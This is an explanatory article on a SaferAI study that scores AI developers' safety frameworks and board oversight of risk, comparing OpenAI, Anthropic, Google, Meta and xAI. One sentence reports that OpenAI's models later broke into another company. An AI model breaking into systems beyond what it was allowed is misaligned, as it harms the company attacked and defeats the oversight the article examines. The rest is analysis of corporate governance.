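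One or more researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. They then combined the scores into four equally weighted areas, which were finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, and its overall score of 34% was the highest of the 12 companies. OpenAI followed with 33%, and the median was 18%.

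OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on board oversight of risk. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety and Security Committee demand reports and lets the board reverse managers' decisions. Anthropic's board approved the policy and received reports but had no dedicated risk committee, so the company scored 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less. On a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its trust.

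OpenAI's high score shows the limits of this method. The company had one of the best-documented board committees in the study, yet seven months later its models broke into another company. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies wrote, not what they did or how well. A company with careful managers but a vague document would also be scored misleadingly, in its case too low.

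Other scores in the study may better explain what went wrong. OpenAI scored 0% for internal audit, meaning its framework described no independent internal team to check whether staff followed the rules. Its committee could demand information but may have had nobody to tell it which questions to ask. OpenAI also scored 0% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, a type of post that seemed to help banks, while Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

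The scores also involve judgement. Another group could reasonably give a vague sentence 25% instead of 50%, though SaferAI published its reasons for each score so readers can check them. SaferAI had also helped G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which finished third of the 12 companies, to write its framework. The study covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, not the 2026 changes.

### Google, Meta and xAI

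The other large American developers have done less to separate safety decisions from ordinary management. The table gives the study's scores for each developer and who has the most say over its board.

| Developer | Who has the most say over directors | Board risk committee score | Overall governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation appoints all of them | 90% | 35% |
| Anthropic | Trust appoints four of seven | 25% | 49% |
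| Google | Founders, with about half the votes at its parent, Alphabet | 10% or less | 12% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 10% or less | 15% |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its owner, SpaceX | 10% or less | 16% |

Google DeepMind wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review changes to its framework, without naming them. Meta described a leadership team, made up of managers rather than directors, that makes decisions about risk. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the danger was serious enough, which leaves the decision almost entirely to the company.

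xAI's conduct also fell short of what it had written. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without the safety report its framework had promised. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking skills exceeded them. The final version, published the following month, left those limits out. Stelling and colleagues do not say whether xAI's directors knew about either decision.

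Low scores don't prove that these companies are more dangerous. Google is old and very profitable, has many internal controls that its framework may not mention, and depends less on investors' money than OpenAI does. Other assessments that count research and published test results rank Google DeepMind well above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead.

If Meta or xAI forms a board committee under the White House accord, its members will depend on one man for re-election. The committee could still do useful work if he wanted it to, but it would have no equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust to keep its members in place against his wishes.
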